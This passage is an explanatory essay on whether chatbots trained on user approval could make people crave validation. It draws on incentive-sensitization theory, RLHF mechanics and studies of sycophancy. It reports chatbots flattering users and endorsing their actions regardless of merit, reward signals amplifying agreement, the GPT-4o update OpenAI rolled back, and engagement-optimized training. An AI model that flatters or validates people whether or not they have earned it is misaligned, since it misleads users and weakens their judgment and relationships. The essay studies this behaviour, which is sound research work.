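# Can chatbots trained to please make people crave approval? Sensitization, tolerance and the evidence

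## The question and the terms it needs

A validation-optimized chatbot is one whose training or product goals reward it, directly or indirectly, for making its users feel approved of. Developers train commercial chatbots partly on users' reactions, and people tend to react well to agreement, so a model can drift toward sycophancy, which means agreeing with, affirming or praising users whether or not they have earned it. Approval is a reward, and some rewards change the people who receive them often. For example, a person who repeatedly takes an addictive drug may come to want it more and more while the pleasure stays the same or fades. The question is whether approval from a chatbot can have a similar effect and, if so, whether the person ends up wanting the chatbot or wanting approval from everyone.

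People already bring many decisions to chatbots. DUB's *AI as a personal decision-making device*, an article from Utrecht University's news site, describes Jeronimo, a recent economics graduate who first used ChatGPT to explain concepts he hadn't understood in class. Once the chatbot could remember earlier conversations, he also asked it about his finances, his stocks, his search for a house and a job, and finally his relationship, including when to end it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has said that young people "don't really make life decisions without asking ChatGPT what they should do" (Fortune, 2025).

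Jeronimo valued the chatbot for a cooler view than his own, and nothing in his account suggests flattery. But imagine a user with the same habits and a chatbot that approves of whatever he brings to it. Ganesh Nair, an 18-year-old from Arkansas, described roughly that experience in CBS News' *More teens say they're using AI for friendship*: "When you're talking to AI, you are always right." The imagined user gets approval for the apartment he picks, the message he sends his sister and the job he turns down. After half a year, at least four things could have happened to him:

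- He enjoys the praise less. "Great decision" pleased him in the first week and now leaves him cold.
- He wants the chatbot more. He reaches for it sooner, over smaller matters, and puts other things off to do it.
- He feels bad without it. An evening's outage makes him restless or low.
- He finds approval from people insufficient. A friend's "sounds fine" used to settle a matter and no longer does.

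None of these four implies another. Someone bored with the praise may keep using the chatbot for its answers, and someone who misses the chatbot badly during an outage may want it no more than they did in the first month. In everyday use, "addiction" covers all four, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count for or against any one of them.

### Liking, wanting and the ways they change

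Liking is the pleasure of an experience while it lasts. Wanting is the pull to seek the experience or to continue it. The two usually occur together, since most people who like chocolate also want it, but *Social 'wanting' dysfunction in autism*, a paper on social reward, places wanting in the anticipation before a reward and liking in its consumption. After some learning, a picture of a chocolate bar can trigger wanting even when there is no chocolate to eat. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, apply the same terms to chatbots. For the imagined user, liking shows in how pleased he is as he reads the reply, while wanting shows earlier, in whether he opens the app and what he gives up to do so.

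Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean incentive salience, the motivational pull that the brain's dopamine systems give to a reward and its cues. This pull can move a person who feels no conscious desire, so a questionnaire about what people want measures it only indirectly.

Sensitization is a growing response to the same stimulus after repeated exposure. A dripping tap that someone barely noticed on Monday can be maddening by Friday, though the drip has not changed. In incentive-sensitization theory, the account of addiction that Robinson and Berridge first published in 1993, the response that grows is wanting. Sensitization would therefore show up as a stronger pull from the same cue and the same reward.

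Tolerance is the opposite of sensitization. The same dose has less and less effect, and a larger dose restores it. For example, a cup of coffee that once kept a person awake stops doing so, and she pours a second. A user who developed tolerance to approval would need more lavish praise to get the glow that a plain "good idea" once gave. Rising consumption alone doesn't establish tolerance, because a person on her third cup may be getting less from each one or may simply want coffee more than before.

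Habituation is also a decline in response, but a milder one. The term implies no counter-reaction or withdrawal. People stop noticing the clock in their own kitchen, for example, and don't suffer when it stops. A change in the stimulus tends to bring the response back, so if users enjoy a chatbot's praise less because of habituation, a new voice or style of compliment should restore some of the pleasure. Habituation and tolerance are harder to distinguish with praise, because a bigger compliment is usually also a different one.

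Withdrawal is the unpleasant state that follows when someone stops after regular use, such as the headache on the first weekend without coffee. It can be identified by its timing, since it starts when use stops and, in the drug cases that Robinson and Berridge discuss, fades within days or weeks. Feeling bad when something ends is not always withdrawal. Kirk and colleagues measure separation distress as the sadness a user feels when conversations end, and people feel some of that when a good friend goes home after a visit.

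A habit is an action that a situation triggers automatically, with little attention or desire behind it. Robinson and Berridge retell a story from the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that the apple he had just eaten was a splendid way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. He had always smoked after eating, so finishing the apple led him to light a cigarette while he was talking. Habits like this surface when attention wanders, and a person acting only from habit does not look for a way around an obstacle. A user who opens the chatbot in every queue and closes it again is therefore probably acting from habit, but if he walks twenty minutes home for a forgotten phone because he needs to ask the chatbot something, he is acting on a want.

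Dependence is difficulty doing without something. A driver who cannot cross her own city without a navigation app depends on it, though she has never craved it. A dependent person becomes less competent or less confident when the thing is missing. Eva Telzer, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, described a similar concern in the same CBS News article, that young people no longer trust themselves to decide and need feedback from AI before they can regard an idea as acceptable.

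Addiction is a stronger claim because it adds loss of control and harm. The standard example is a gambler who has lost the rent, sincerely promised to stop, and bets again the next night. Kirk and colleagues similarly distinguish common, mild excess, in which an activity crowds out sleep or exercise, from rare, severe cases that damage health and livelihood.

In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that many used "dependence", "addiction", "reliance" and "compulsive use" interchangeably. One of the studies presents AI dependency as a recognized form of behavioral addiction. Another distinguishes the two, arguing that dependence may lead to poor time management but generally lacks addiction's severe effects on health and social life. Neither the American diagnostic manual nor the World Health Organization's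 classification includes chatbot use. According to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, the American manual recognizes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming as a condition for further study, while the WHO classification includes both gambling and gaming disorder.

### Wanting the chatbot, or wanting approval from anyone

If wanting has grown in the imagined user, it matters a good deal what he now wants. He may want the chatbot itself, and open it when he sees its icon, hears its notification sound or feels a moment's doubt before a decision. Or he may want approval more in general, including from his manager, his sister or strangers online.

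Evidence that a user wants the chatbot more does not show that he wants approval more. Robinson and Berridge note that sensitized "wanting" can focus narrowly on one target, because the person has learned to connect that target with particular cues. A man who cannot walk past a slot machine may have no interest in poker. Similarly, a user might find the chatbot's approval hard to resist and be indifferent to his manager's. He might also want the chatbot for reasons that have little to do with approval, since it is quick, always available and often right.

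The two kinds of change would tend to affect behavior in opposite ways. Someone who wanted more approval from everyone should fish for more compliments, post more photographs and ask more friends what they think. Someone who wanted only the chatbot's approval might do less of all this, because he would have a better source. Finding human approval insufficient is a third kind of change, and it may mean only that he enjoys a friend's lukewarm "sounds fine" less than before. That is a change in liking, and a person can like something less without wanting it more.

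To test for a general change, researchers would have to measure how much people want approval from sources other than the chatbot, before and after they use it. Suitable survey questions already exist. In *Investigating the Link Between Liking Versus Wanting Self-Esteem and Depression*, Bushman, Moeller and colleagues (2012) asked 867 American adults to think of their favorite boost to self-esteem, such as praise, and to rate from 1 to 5 how pleasant it was and how much they wanted it. The same people rated food, alcohol, sex, a paycheck and seeing their best friend. The questions separate liking from wanting and can apply to praise from any source. But each person answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether anyone's wanting had grown.

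*Sincere praise and flattery* (Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2023) treats praise-seeking as a personality trait that varies between people and can be measured with a standard questionnaire. If heavy chatbot users score high on it, they may have done so before they started using chatbots. The paper also separates sincere praise, which depends on how well the person did, from flattery, which is positive regardless. A chatbot that approves of everything is giving flattery. A user could therefore develop a taste for flattery while losing patience with candid judgment, and a questionnaire that asked only about "approval" would not distinguish wanting flattery from wanting sincere praise.

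### What would show sensitization

Much of the evidence that people cite first is weak, most obviously frequent use. Marcus, a 24-year-old who spoke to Dazed, a fashion and culture magazine, consults ChatGPT two or three times a day on matters such as whether to eat out or which album to play. He says he sees no reason to wait for a busy friend when the chatbot can help him decide in seconds. Convenience is enough to explain daily use, and it would also explain increasing use if the chatbot got better or he found new tasks for it.

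Enjoyment is also a poor sign of incentive sensitization, which concerns wanting rather than liking. A person who says she loves talking to a chatbot is reporting liking. If she uses it more because she enjoys it more, her behavior needs no special explanation.

Users themselves also talk of addiction and compulsion. Nair called AI "the new addiction", and the Dazed writer found her urge to ask ChatGPT about a weeknight drink "silly but compulsive". These remarks matter because loss of control is partly something only the person can report. But people use the word "addicted" loosely. Kirk and colleagues cite a finding that half of Americans describe themselves as addicted to their phones, and it seems unlikely that half meet any clinical standard. Someone who says "addicted" may mean that they have tried to stop and failed, or only that they feel guilty about their screen time.

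Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, apply this point to researchers as well as users. They count at least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction", all modeled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and that existing research does not provide it. That seems a fair standard for addiction, but it doesn't apply to sensitization. Wanting could grow modestly in a user whose life is going well, and might not grow at all in one who is distressed over a chatbot.

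Better evidence would consist of the following observations, made on the same people over time:

1. Wanting rises. The pull toward the chatbot is stronger after weeks or months of use than at the start. A survey taken at one moment cannot show this, and most of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed were of that kind. A comparison group helps too, because exams or a breakup could send anyone to a chatbot more often.

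2. Wanting rises more than liking. If both climb together, the person may just have grown fond of the thing. Liking need not fall, however: Robinson and Berridge are explicit that it may decline or stay level.

3. Cues trigger the wanting. It should flare up at the notification or at the moment of doubt, more strongly than it did early on and more strongly than in people who use the chatbot casually. Some response to cues is ordinary learning, as anyone who has walked past a bakery knows.

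4. The wanting lasts after a break. A craving that disappears within a week of stopping looks more like withdrawal. The timing of this test needs care, because Robinson and Berridge report that after very heavy drug use, tolerance and withdrawal can mask sensitization for days or weeks. A test on the second day of a break might miss it.

Wanting can increase relative to liking because wanting rises or because liking falls. Suppose a user rates both on a scale from 0 to 100 and starts with wanting at 50 and liking at 70. If wanting rises to 70 and liking stays the same, wanting has gained 20 points on liking, and sensitization is a possible explanation. If wanting stays at 50 and liking falls to 50, the relative gain is the same, but the user has become bored with the praise and kept up his old routine. Habituation can explain the boredom, and habit can explain the routine. A study that reports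 only that wanting has risen relative to liking, without giving the two trends separately, can't distinguish between these cases.

To test whether people crave approval in general, researchers would need the same observations with a different target. For example, the cue could be a colleague about to comment on a piece of work, and the wanting would be for the colleague's approval. Even a steep, lasting rise in the urge to open the app would not show whether people have this broader craving.

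## How chatbots learn to give approval, and why it works as a reward

Repeated approval could change what a person wants only if the chatbot gives approval often and the person finds it rewarding. A chatbot can learn to flatter even if its developers didn't intend it to, because the usual training method can turn raters' slight preference for flattering answers into a strong tendency to flatter.

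### From ratings to behavior

A chatbot begins as a language model that predicts text, and developers then train it on examples of good answers. Approval tends to enter at the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which goes roughly like this:

1. People judge answers. A paid rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, or a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
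2. Developers train a reward model on these judgments. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score that predicts how much people would like the answer. It has no access to anyone's reasons, so if raters tend to pick answers that agree with them, agreement raises the score.
3. The chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.
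4. Developers release the new version, and its users' reactions can become data for the next one.

Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one opens with "Great question." Raters slightly prefer the one with praise, picking it 55 times in 100. Reward models commonly represent such a preference as a difference in score equal to the natural logarithm of the odds, so praise adds ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points. Suppose also that before training on these scores, the chatbot opens 20% of its answers with praise, which is odds of 1 to 4.

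Training pushes the chatbot toward higher scores, while a penalty discourages it from straying far from its starting behavior. With the standard penalty, the best the chatbot can do is:

*odds of praise after training = odds before training × e^(score gap / β)*

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and when it is small, the scores dominate. At a β of 0.1, the chatbot opens 65% of its answers with praise. At 0.05 it opens 93% with praise, although the raters still prefer praise by only 55 to 45. The algorithm is designed to find the answers that score best, not to match the share of raters who like praise.

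A second signal can limit this. If another part of the reward subtracts 0.15 points for unearned praise, the gap shrinks to 0.05, and about 41% of answers open with praise at the same β of 0.05. If the developers then weaken the second signal, the share rises back toward 93%.

These numbers are invented, but 55 to 45 is close to the split in real preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how much answers in three public datasets agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. Splitting the ties evenly gives about 55 to 45. The same calculation gives 54 to 46 for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 51 to 49 for Community Alignment, which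 has raters from five countries.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

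The researchers also tested the amplification step by selecting answers that scored well with the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, and by training a model to produce such answers. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The worked example has only one feature to exploit, but a real reward model scores many at once, and some of them lower the score of flattering answers.

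Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a different objection, that much of the agreement raters reward is deserved. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred agreeable answers by 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. For the same kind of invalid claim in the other datasets, raters favored agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but disfavored it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

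That seems right for sycophancy, but it matters less for craving, because a user who is correctly told he is right has still received approval. The same researchers note that a model rewarded for agreeing with valid claims could learn to agree with claims in general.

AI judges can introduce a similar bias when they replace human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic answers. They trained a small model using scoring instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, emphasizing the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. This effect is modest given that the values were chosen to produce it, and values picked at random sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it.

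Developers can also skip ratings and reward whatever keeps people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers did this at Chai Research, which runs a social chatbot app. They trained a reward model on signs of engagement collected automatically from users' conversations. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the system discarded the low-scoring ones. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, the method increased the average length of conversations by up to 70% and user retention by more than 30%.

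The chatbot was GPT-J, a small model even in 2023, and the tests did not show that its replies became more flattering. Longer conversations and more returning users could also mean that it had simply become better at conversation. But the experiment did show that a chatbot can be optimized for engagement without anyone rating its answers. If approval helps keep people talking, this kind of training will favor it.

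### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that had been available in ChatGPT for about a year. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. This resembles the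 worked example after the second signal weakens, though OpenAI did not publish the weights.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the company released it because of the users' reactions.

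A few days before the postmortem, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it "focused too much on short-term feedback." Trial users liked the model, but the company withdrew it within days. This does not show that people enjoy praise at first and soon tire of it, because OpenAI published no ratings from the same people over time, and the full release reached far more users, with far more varied problems, than the trial had.

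Developers may also train chatbots to flatter users on purpose. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin said chatbots were deliberately trained to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their own personalities.

### How much approval chatbots give

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) is the best-known comparison of chatbot and human advice. The researchers gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all cases in which the community had decided they were. In one post, the writer had found no trash cans in a park and left bags of garbage hanging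 from a branch. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable," while the top human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their trash home.

On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. They also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents. But The Decoder reports that Gemini sided with the writer in 18% of the Reddit disputes, compared with 79% for Qwen, so heavy approval is avoidable.

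Cheng and colleagues summarize their results by saying that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans," but the figure is in percentage points. In the preprint, released under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a table for the advice questions gives an endorsement rate of 39.1% for humans and 77% to 94% for the models. The models' average is about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. A 49% relative increase would put the models' average at only about 58%. The Science paper also gives 48 for these questions. The 49 may be the average of the results on the three datasets, which are 48, 51 and 47.

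The 87% also needs qualifying because it leaves out every answer that took no explicit position on what the user had done. On the advice questions, that was most answers, between 57% and 86% of each model's and 68% of the humans'. When all answers are counted, most of the models still explicitly endorsed the user's action more often than humans did. GPT-5 did so about 39% of the time and GPT-4o about 19%, compared with about 12% for humans, but two of the smaller models did so no more often than humans.

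The team ran these tests between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models. Other work from 2025 found a similar weakness on factual questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test of seven model families in which the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%) when a user merely stated a mistaken opinion.

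In the most recent measurements, published in October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and counted agreement only when the user's claim needed correcting. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message increased this agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also increased it, even when the personality was someone else's, while long stretches of neutral text slightly reduced it. A chatbot with a memory, like the one Jeronimo used for his finances and his relationship, may therefore become more approving as it stores more information about its user.

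Training a chatbot to sound warm can also make it more sycophantic, even without ratings or a reward model. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote the replies in real chatbot conversations to be warmer, while trying to preserve their content, and trained five models on the result. The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion.

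As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so the damage probably came from the warmth rather than from the extra training. Making chatbots more like companions may therefore have the side effect of making them agree with users more.

### How people respond to it

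Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged against them and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and to stay polite in both cases.

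People who received approval became more certain that they had been right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving one.

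Participants also preferred the approving chatbot. In the live conversations, they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted its competence and integrity more. They were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The quality ratings roughly measure liking, and the willingness to return roughly measures wanting. Each person answered once, after a single conversation, so the experiment shows that approval attracts people but not whether the attraction grows.

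The experiment also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to take neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference in willingness to return may therefore come from people avoiding a chatbot that had just told them they behaved badly, rather than from a desire for praise. The experiment cannot separate these two motives.

Outside the laboratory, reactions to flattery vary widely. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, used search terms related to sycophancy to collect 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Many users found the compliments irritating, and one described screaming inside at every reply that opened with praise. Others, particularly people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, sought affirmation.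 About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, but this figure does not measure how many users are affected.

### Whether the brain treats machine approval as a reward

Approval from other people activates some of the same brain areas as money. The striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain, receives dopamine signals and responds to many kinds of reward. Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of Social and Monetary Rewards in the Human Striatum*, scanned people while they won money in a simple gambling task and, separately, while they read what strangers supposedly thought of them. Good reports about their character activated parts of the striatum that overlapped with those activated by money.

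Meshi, Morawetz and Heekeren (2013) linked this response to behavior outside the scanner in *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self relative to gains for others predicts social media use*. The more strongly the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, responded when participants were praised, compared with when they saw someone else praised, the more intensively they used Facebook. Its response to winning money did not predict Facebook use. The study measured people only once, so a strong response to praise could have led to heavier use or resulted from it.

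These findings make it plausible that approval could engage the system that incentive-sensitization theory describes, but they don't show that approval sensitizes that system. Researchers also can't tell from activity in the striatum whether a person is enjoying the praise or wanting more of it, because both can accompany the same signal.

In both studies the approval supposedly came from people, whereas a chatbot's approval comes from a machine and is often unconditional. Fujiwara and colleagues also scanned their participants and found that the nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to sincere praise than to flattery. A chatbot that approves of everything might therefore offer a weaker reward than an honest friend.

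How rewarding a chatbot's flattery is depends on whether users notice it. Cheng and colleagues report in their preprint that, in written comments after the live conversations, 7% of participants with the approving chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those with the disapproving one. If people take flattery for a fair judgment, it may be as rewarding as sincere praise.

Evidence that machine praise pleases people is older than modern chatbots. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon Sycophants*, had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised their contributions. Participants who knew that the praise had nothing to do with their performance still felt better, and thought better of the computer, than people who received no evaluation did. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, cite further studies in which computer flattery pleased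 people who recognized it as insincere.

Robots can have a similar effect. In *Two is better than one*, Shiomi and colleagues (2020) had robots or on-screen characters praise people who were learning a sequence of finger taps. People praised by two of these agents improved more by the next day than people praised by only one. But these are effects on mood and learning, which are only indirect evidence of how the brain responds.

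Knowing that a message comes from a machine seems to reduce its value. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) compared human and AI replies to participants who had described something they were going through. The AI's replies made participants feel more heard than the human replies did, but participants felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply.

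Cheng and colleagues also found that people valued a reply less when they thought it came from an AI. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, an AI wrote every reply, but the half of participants who believed a person had written it rated it higher and were more willing to return to its author. Even so, approval increased willingness to return by almost a point on the seven-point scale, and it made people equally sure of themselves whether they thought it came from an AI or a person.

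## How sensitization makes wanting grow without liking

Cheng and colleagues showed that a single approving conversation makes people more willing to return to a chatbot. A user who has asked such a chatbot about his apartment, his job and his message to his sister has had hundreds of these conversations, and his desire to return may have grown with them. Incentive-sensitization theory explains how a person's desire for a reward could grow while the pleasure it gives stays the same.

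Robinson and Berridge devised the theory because the usual explanation of drug addiction left too much unexplained. According to that explanation, people start taking a drug for pleasure, build up tolerance, and then keep taking it to avoid withdrawal. But nicotine gives little pleasure, cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, and many people relapse months after detoxification, when withdrawal is long over.

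### The three premises

The theory combines three claims:

1. Repeated, intermittent use of an addictive drug sensitizes the mesolimbic dopamine system in vulnerable people. This system runs from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and neighboring areas. Once it is sensitized, the same dose releases more dopamine than before.
2. The change lasts for months or years after the person stops taking the drug.
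3. Dopamine produces incentive salience, the pull of a reward and its cues, but not the pleasure of the reward.

If all three are true, a vulnerable person who takes a drug repeatedly will feel a stronger and stronger pull from its cues, whether the pleasure grows, fades or stays the same. The pull comes in bursts because a sensitized system overreacts to cues but is not always overactive.

The first premise came from animal experiments in the 1980s, in which repeated doses of amphetamine or cocaine made animals more and more active. At the time, most neuroscientists, including Robinson and Berridge, believed that dopamine produced pleasure. If it did, a sensitized drug user should enjoy each dose more and might even need less, which isn't what happens in addiction. Much of the theory depends on the third premise because it removes this difficulty.

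The second premise is that sensitization differs from tolerance. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, both can develop at once in many of the same dopamine-related neurons, through separate molecular processes. Tolerance fades when drug use stops, but sensitization can grow over several weeks of abstinence. If approval worked the same way, a user who gave up his chatbot might find its notifications harder to ignore after a month than after a few days.

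### Evidence that wanting and liking can separate

A rat licks its lips when it tastes something sweet and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human baby does. Researchers use these expressions to measure liking. In experiments that Robinson and Berridge describe, researchers destroyed 98% to 99% of the dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. The rats never again chose to eat, drink or pursue any other reward. Yet when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats showed the normal signs of pleasure. They could also learn to dislike the taste, which suggests that their expressions still reflected how they valued it.

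Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they didn't show more pleasure in it. Similarly, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they say they like it, and Parkinson's patients with depleted dopamine give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes.

Experiments also support the claim that the pull can work without conscious desire. Robinson and Berridge describe one in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The dose was too low to produce any feeling or detectable change in the heart and circulation. The users said that both buttons delivered a placebo and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users similarly worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo.

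These experiments show that people can pursue a reward they don't notice, but not that the pull had grown with repeated use.

### What happens to Parkinson's patients on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, and with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Unmedicated patients are less prone to behavioral addictions than other people, but some patients on these drugs start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. In *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework*, Fleury, Pirondini and colleagues (2026) report these behaviors in 14% of patients on agonists, 7.2% of those on levodopa and 17.7% of those on both.

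These rates are from a single point in time, and more patients develop compulsions later. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years. Of those who had no compulsions at the start, an estimated 46.1% developed one within five years. The figure was 51.5% for patients who had taken an agonist at some point and 12.4% for those who never had. Higher doses and longer treatment were each linked to more compulsions.

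Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, and only 55 of the patients never took an agonist. But Parkinson's disease can't be the whole explanation, because people who take agonists for restless legs syndrome or a type of pituitary tumor can also develop compulsions. The disease probably adds to the risk, since Fleury and colleagues report that compulsions are more common in Parkinson's patients than in people with restless legs.

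About 3% to 5% of Parkinson's patients take their medication compulsively. Some visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* describes a brain-imaging study in which levodopa released more dopamine in the ventral striatum in these patients than in others on similar treatment. This region includes the nucleus accumbens. According to Robinson and Berridge, the amount released correlated with how compulsively patients said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

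These findings are strong evidence that dopamine drives wanting in people, but weaker evidence for lasting sensitization, because Corvol and colleagues also found that the compulsions gradually disappeared after patients stopped taking agonists. A drug that stimulates dopamine receptors can increase wanting while it is in the body without causing permanent change. The link between compulsions and length of treatment suggests that something builds up, but Fleury and colleagues say researchers still debate whether repeated doses release more and more dopamine, and they note that the imaging studies are small.

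Intense liking may do more to start a compulsion than the theory implies, even if it doesn't sustain it. In the only study to follow patients whose mood rose and fell with their medication, euphoria after a dose was more strongly associated with addiction-like behavior than low mood between doses was.

### Liking does not have to fall

People often take the theory to mean that addicts want a drug more and like it less. Linnet (2014), in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, reads it this way. He cites as support a study in which 12 people with gambling disorder showed a weaker response to winning in the ventral striatum than 12 healthy people did. Some critics read the theory the same way and object that many addicts enjoy their drug as much as ever.

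The theory requires only that wanting grow out of proportion to liking, not that liking fall. Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame for the confusion, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in moderate decline. They drew it that way to accommodate the common belief that tolerance reduces a drug's pleasure, although they wrote in the same paper that there was little objective evidence for this. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder said they wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it "remained high and stable."

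The weak response to winning in Linnet's example is not on its own evidence of sensitization, because the theory does not predict whether that response will fall.

### A model of the growing pull

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put the idea into mathematical form. For a cue that comes immediately before a reward, the main version of their model is:

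*pull of the cue = κ × learned value of the reward*

The learned value is the reward the person expects from past experience. The factor κ (kappa) represents the current state of the body and the dopamine system. When κ is 1, the cue's pull equals the learned value. Hunger raises κ above 1 for food cues, and a large meal lowers it below 1. Sensitization is a lasting rise in κ.

Suppose a user gets 10 units of pleasure from a chatbot's approval and has learned to expect it when a reply starts to appear. At first κ is 1, so the pull is also 10. He can instead have dinner with a friend, which has a pull of 12 and gives him 12 units of pleasure, so he goes to dinner. If sensitization raises κ to 1.5 for the chatbot, its pull rises to 15 while the pleasure stays at 10. Now he stays home with the chatbot and gets 10 units of pleasure instead of 12. He may know that he would enjoy dinner more, because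 his expectations haven't changed.

Wanting can grow whether or not liking falls. In the same example, if he comes to enjoy the praise less and its value drops to 7, a κ of 1.5 still gives a pull of 10.5, slightly more than he felt at the beginning.

Wanting can also grow without any change in κ. A new user does not know what the chatbot will give him, and the chatbot's learned value rises as he finds out. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, learning is fast at first and then levels off. At their learning rate, a reward worth 10 would have a learned value of about 6.3 after three steps and 9.6 after ten. A study that starts with people's first conversations should therefore find that wanting rises even if nobody becomes sensitized. Sensitization would show up as a further rise after learning has leveled off.

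Unlike learning, κ can change the pull of a cue at once. In one experiment, rats learned that a tone came before a solution three times as salty as seawater, which they disliked. The researchers then depleted the rats' sodium, giving them an appetite for salt they had never had. When the rats next heard the tone, neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, fired as strongly as they did for a tone that signaled sugar. The rats had not tasted salt since becoming deficient, so they couldn't have learned that they would now enjoy it. Because the value of the salt changed from negative to positive, Zhang and colleagues model this case by adding the logarithm of κ instead of multiplying by κ.

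A second experiment tested sensitization itself. Rats learned that one cue came before a second cue, which in turn came before sugar. The general form of the model is:

*pull = κ × immediate reward + γ × learned value of what comes next*

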